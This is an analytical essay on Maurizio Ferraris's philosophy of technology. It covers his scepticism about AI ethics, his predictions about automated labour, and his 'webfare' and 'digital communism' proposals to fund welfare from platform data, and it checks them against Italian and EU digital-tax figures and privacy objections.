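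He also objects to the role that ethics gives philosophers, and complained to Fossati Levi that technology companies want them as a kind of military chaplain. He added that ethics is itself a set of prejudices. For example, an algorithm that treats Sunday as the day of rest disadvantages people who rest on Friday or Saturday. By 2024 he was calling the primacy of ethics over technology harmful, because it uses up effort that could go into something constructive.

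In much of this, Ferraris attacks a position that few people hold. Only a year earlier, he had written in *Archeologia dello spirito* that those who speak of the ethics of AI want to enlighten the people who program machines, not to moralize the machines. With the rounded tip, he also concedes most of what developers want when they try to make a model safe, which they can do without believing that it has a conscience.

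The knife is also a poor comparison because its maker rounds the tip once and knows what the change will do. A model is used in situations that its developers never thought of, and it selects among possible means, so they have to train general tendencies into it, such as checking with the user before deleting anything. Dog training is a closer comparison. A dog isn't a moral agent, and no one holds it responsible as they would a person, but its owner still has good reason to teach it not to bite.

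*If ChatGPT is just a tool* accepts that ChatGPT is a tool but draws nearly the opposite lesson. Everyone learns to use cutlery as a child, but surgeons train for years before they use a scalpel, and AI is more complex than a scalpel. Calling something a tool therefore doesn't settle how much care it needs. Ferraris would probably agree, since he wants humanists to spend less time on warnings and to propose practical measures that would make the technology serve social justice.

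## Jobs, automated labour and payment for data

Ferraris expects machines to take over most of the work people do for a living, and he thinks this is good news. In a column for the left-wing daily *il manifesto*, Ferraris (2019) predicted that machines would soon do all human labour, including the work of delivery riders, Amazon staff and tomato pickers, whom commentators usually cite to show that drudgery survives. He reasoned that a machine would always be cheaper than a person because it doesn't get tired and has no needs or rights. He called the fear of losing one's job the mother of all fears and blamed it for populism.

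He repeated the argument to Francia in December 2021. He said that the two of them were already free because neither did repetitive work that a machine could take over, and that he tells his students he has never worked a day in his life. He granted that billions of people can't say the same, but he was certain that machines would free them too, and he hoped it would happen soon.

Ferraris thinks that once machines do the producing, a few people will live by creating things that machines can't, but that this is too rare to be the norm, whereas everyone consumes. A column on the website AgroToday, which seems to be his and to date from early 2022, argues that someone can invent a machine that makes pizza or writes articles, but not one that eats the pizza or reads the articles. Goods have value because people need or want them, so nothing would have value in a world of automata. Consumption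 here includes books, education and politics. In *Webfare*, an essay in a journal for professional trainers, Ferraris (2021) gives the example of the senators of ancient Rome, who had time to deliberate because slaves did the work, though he calls slavery a perfect but inhuman automation.

The pizza example shows that production is pointless without consumers, but not that any particular consumer will get any pizza. Suppose Bruno loses his call-centre job to a chatbot. He still gets hungry, and in Ferraris's sense his hunger still gives pizza its value, but he needs money to buy one. So people could be necessary as a species while a great many of them are poor. Ferraris sees this, so he pairs his optimism about work with a plan for paying people.

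ChatGPT undermined Ferraris's distinction between jobs that were safe from automation and jobs that were not. In December 2021 he told a journalist that no machine could do her job, and a year later anyone could ask a chatbot for an article. Meanwhile, people still deliver pizzas, though he had expected machines to replace delivery riders soon. Università di Torino's *Che fare?* (2025), the programme of a conference on webfare that he helped to lead, cites the economist John Maynard Keynes's prediction of about a century ago that people today would work fifteen hours a week. The organisers call it glaringly wrong and point to the riders who fill the streets. They add that everyone, including children and the unemployed, works all day, seven days a week, by producing value on the web. Ferraris had already said in 2019 that people produce data without pay, but his timetable for the end of ordinary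 jobs seems to have changed.

### Whether losing a repetitive job is a liberation

If machines take over jobs more slowly than Ferraris expected, that counts against his "near future" of 2019 but not against the view that machines will do this work eventually. Whether losing these jobs is a liberation depends on what happens to people like Bruno afterwards. If he leaves the call centre for another repetitive job, in a shop and at lower pay, it would be odd to call that liberation.

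Ferraris could answer that this is why webfare has to come first. That's a fair answer, but it makes the liberation depend on the money. Repetitive work also may not be what people most want to lose. The webfare project's home page at the Politecnico di Torino lists a study in which 202 workers rated how pointless 171 workplace tasks seemed. The study starts from the idea that people may find some tasks in a job meaningful and others not, and a repetitive task could be either.

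### How webfare is supposed to work

Suppose a beekeeper named Bruno watches videos about keeping bees through the winter. The platform records what he watches, when he pauses and what he buys afterwards. In *Webfare*, Ferraris traces these records back to a click on "accept all cookies". One such record is worth nothing by itself, but combined with records from millions of other people, it helps a company sell advertising, predict what someone like Bruno will want, and teach machines to do what people do. Ferraris gives dictation software as an example of this last use.

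Ferraris calls this combined record capital and also "artificial intelligence", which he describes as just a distillate of what people do on the web. The platforms gain much more from it than the users, who own their data only formally. Bruno can't compare his records with other people's, has no tools to extract anything from them and can't resell them. Ferraris calls the difference surplus value, Karl Marx's term for what workers produce beyond their wages. He describes the platforms as factories whose unpaid workers don't complain because the work neither tires nor bores them. He therefore argues that part of the surplus should pay for welfare and for retraining people whose jobs disappear.

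The obvious objection is that the platforms already pay Bruno in kind, with videos, maps and email. The AgroToday column dismisses these services as beads exchanged for treasure. But Bruno may well have saved his bees thanks to a free video, and nobody can measure the surplus without subtracting what these services are worth to him.

Ferraris admits that measurement is a problem. He offers the rule that less privacy means more data, but concedes that it covers only the quantity of data, not their quality. He doesn't trust company accounts either. In *Dal Welfare al Webfare*, a *La Stampa* article of 22 November, Ferraris (2021) remarks that Amazon declares modest profits although the divorce settlement of its founder's wife equalled Austria's GDP. The settlement was worth under 40 billion dollars, less than a tenth of Austria's GDP. It also consisted of shares, whose price reflects the profits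 investors expect in future, so it isn't evidence of hidden profits.

Ferraris argues more convincingly that without users the platforms would have no data and nobody to advertise to. This is true of users as a whole, but a platform would lose little if Bruno alone left, so he can't expect much for his data. Ferraris also claims that a penniless person's data are much like those of the richest man on earth, and he hopes that webfare will make human equality a fact. The two people's records may be equally long, but advertisers pay more to reach people who can buy something.

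### A tax, or a copy of the data

One of the two main ways he has proposed of getting the money is a tax. In 2019 he wanted a European tax on the collection of data as well as on advertising revenue. In the *La Stampa* article he added that if users asked platforms to pay for their data, the platforms would have to hand over something, however little. The payments would work like the receipts a bar issues, revealing how much value the platforms were making in the EU so that governments could tax it fairly. He wanted the proceeds to go into education and retraining for people who lose their jobs, to prepare them to spot openings for new kinds of work. He ruled out handing the money to everyone or using it for a citizens' income.

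In the other, citizens reclaim their data. Article 20 of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, lets people obtain a computer-readable copy of the personal data they have provided to a company and pass it to someone else. Bruno's own file would be useless to him, so Ferraris wants intermediaries to pool the files of millions of people and sell access to them on a public data exchange. The AgroToday column describes a hypothetical health authority that sells its patients' anonymised medical and social media data and spends the proceeds on care. It also suggests that the Egyptian Museum in Turin could combine its visitor data with the visitors' social media records.

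Only the tax takes anything from the platforms. When people reclaim their data, the platform keeps its own copy and the money comes from new buyers. The column presents this as an advantage because it leaves existing wealth alone, but it means the platforms keep the surplus that Ferraris complains about. The intermediaries also can't bargain as a trade union does, because they have nothing to withhold. A data strike would require people to delete their records or leave the platforms, and webfare relies on them doing neither.

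Article 20 is also a poor fit for language models. Other people wrote nearly all the text used to train ChatGPT, so Bruno can't reclaim it from OpenAI as data he provided. If payment followed contribution, people who write encyclopedia entries and newspaper articles would have a better claim on OpenAI than someone who watches videos. When developers train models on the models' own attempts at problems, they depend less on new human records, which weakens everyone's claim.

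### What a tax would raise

Italy already taxes platforms. OCPI's *Le imposte sui servizi digitali in Italia e in Europa*, a note from a public finance observatory at Milan's Catholic University, gives the rate as 3% of revenue from certain digital services, for companies with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million. The tax has existed since 2020. It raised €637 million in 2025, 40% more than the year before, as Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Web tax su del 40%, global minimum tax flop* (2026) reports from the Court of Auditors' figures. As an illustration, with a population of about 59 million:

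$$\frac{€637\ \text{million}}{59\ \text{million people}} \approx €10.80\ \text{per person per year}$$

At 3%, the tax's yield of €637 million comes to about €11 a person each year. Raising the rate would increase that, but the yield implies at most about €21 billion of taxed revenue, or €360 a person. Even if the state took all of it and the companies kept operating, each person would get only €30 a month. Other versions of webfare could raise more, because the tax doesn't cover everything technology companies earn. A European tax might also raise more per person. Euronews' *Esclusiva* (2026) puts the possible yield of an EU-wide digital levy at up to €25 billion a year, which is about €56 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million people.

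Dividing the money by the whole population is a little unfair to Ferraris, though, because he wanted to spend it on people who lose their jobs. If a retraining course cost €5,000 (a made-up figure), €637 million would pay for about 127,000 courses. That would be a serious programme, but it wouldn't be a new income for humanity, and the state already spends the money on something else.

The global minimum tax on multinationals' profits brought Italy only €46 million, 12% of what the government had forecast. There may be several reasons for the shortfall, but it fits Ferraris's suspicion that declared profits are a poor measure of the platforms' gains.

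### Digital communism

In autumn 2025 Einaudi published *Comunismo digitale*, in which Ferraris turns webfare into a political programme. He argues that the United States leaves people free but lets a few companies keep the value of everyone's data, while China redistributes that value but controls its citizens. He adds that President Trump wants control of the platforms without any redistribution. Europe, he argues, could have both freedom and redistribution. In an interview with *La Stampa*, he described a communism without expropriation or violence. The scheme would be voluntary and much less disruptive than the word "communism" suggests.

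On 17 November 2025 the Politecnico announced a research project to test the idea, with €1.53 million from Italy's Ministry of University and Research. Ferraris leads it with Tania Cerquitelli, a computer scientist at the Politecnico, which is to build a platform where people can see and control what they share, with a "data pedigree" that makes each item traceable. The first trial may involve a Swiss pension fund. Members would let the fund lend or sell a "digital twin", or copy, of their data, and the fund would use the income instead of raising contributions.

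Judging by the tax figures, that will probably be hard. To bring in even €50 a month for each member, the fund would need to earn €600 a year from each person's data. That is well above the €360 of taxed revenue per Italian, even though the platforms have far better tools and far more users. Medical or financial records might fetch more than browsing records, but people have the most reason to keep them private.

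Privacy was the main worry in *Comunismo digitale (una proposta politica)* (2025), a discussion on the mailing list of Nexa, an internet research centre. Giulio De Petra advised against reading the book, and another member replied "tragically unfeasible", but neither gave reasons. A contributor who signs as 380° asked which computer scientists Ferraris had consulted about building privacy into a network from the start, with encrypted and anonymous communication. 380° also asked what Ferraris thought of collecting as little data as possible and forbidding companies to pass it on, and whether he knew of existing systems that allow anonymous payments.

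Ferraris replied through an intermediary that he was working with Cerquitelli and her group, that a dialogue with her at the end of the book would clear up some points, and that they were studying the rest with the technologists. His reply answered the first question and postponed the others. After reading the Politecnico's announcement, 380° objected that webfare depends on selling the digital twins that privacy tools exist to stop third parties from making.

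Anonymising the data would only partly resolve that conflict. To link Bruno's medical records to his social media posts, someone first has to know that both are his. Even after that person removes his name, a buyer might recognise him as the only man in town who keeps bees and lost his father last spring. Engineers can reduce such risks by releasing only totals for large groups, but buyers will usually pay less for those.

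### The quarrel over surveillance capitalism

Ferraris shows little patience with such fears in his *Corriere* column of 23 December 2025. It answered a 20 December editorial by Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who writes on the ethics of technology, and Sebastiano Maffettone, a political philosopher. By Ferraris's account, they deplored American "surveillance capitalism", the business of recording people's behaviour to predict and steer it for profit. They concluded that the least one could do was build an ethics in defence of the human, which they called a timid attempt at critical thought.

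Ferraris took his title from a warning at French railway stations that one train may hide another. He wrote that complaints about America hide China, where the state really does watch people to control them. They also hide Europeans' failure to collect and invest their own data, which could, for example, top up pensions, fund health care or support people who have lost their jobs but still produce data. This list of uses is wider than in 2021, when he stressed retraining and culture.

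Ferraris rejects the term "surveillance capitalism" because he thinks watching people without punishing or rewarding them isn't surveillance. He says platforms want money and leave us entirely free, even to starve. The AgroToday column adds that surveillance is a cost capitalists have no interest in bearing.

The difference in motives matters, since an advertiser who knows about Bruno's bees can't arrest him. But Ferraris's definition of surveillance is too narrow. A landlord who hides a camera in a tenant's bedroom is spying even if he never acts on what he sees. Records can also lead to rewards and punishments when lenders or insurers use them, and the Politecnico's announcement lists wider access to credit and insurance as a benefit of webfare. A loan given to Bruno because of his data would be a reward, so webfare could involve surveillance even by Ferraris's own definition.

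Ferraris also doesn't address what seems to worry his opponents most. In *Sorveglianza digitale*, Benanti (2026) argues that surveillance is built into the structure of digital systems and isn't a side effect. In a later *Corriere* article, Benanti and Maffettone (2026) wrote that the real danger is the colonisation of people's inner lives, above all their ability to question themselves. A platform could do that without punishing anyone, and paying people for their data wouldn't prevent it.

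Ferraris complains that ethics works only in people's hearts or on the pages of newspapers, and that people disagree endlessly about what is good. He has a point about pensions, which need money. But ethics often takes effect through law, as with the right to reclaim one's data. That right comes from the privacy rules he criticises in the same column as based on a confusion of freedom with secrecy.

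Ferraris ends by appealing to Immanuel Kant, arguing that because we can act for the benefit of humanity, we must. Kant's principle is usually the reverse, that if we ought to do something, we can. People can't do everything that would benefit humanity, so the case for webfare depends on whether it would do more good than alternatives such as a higher tax on the same platforms.
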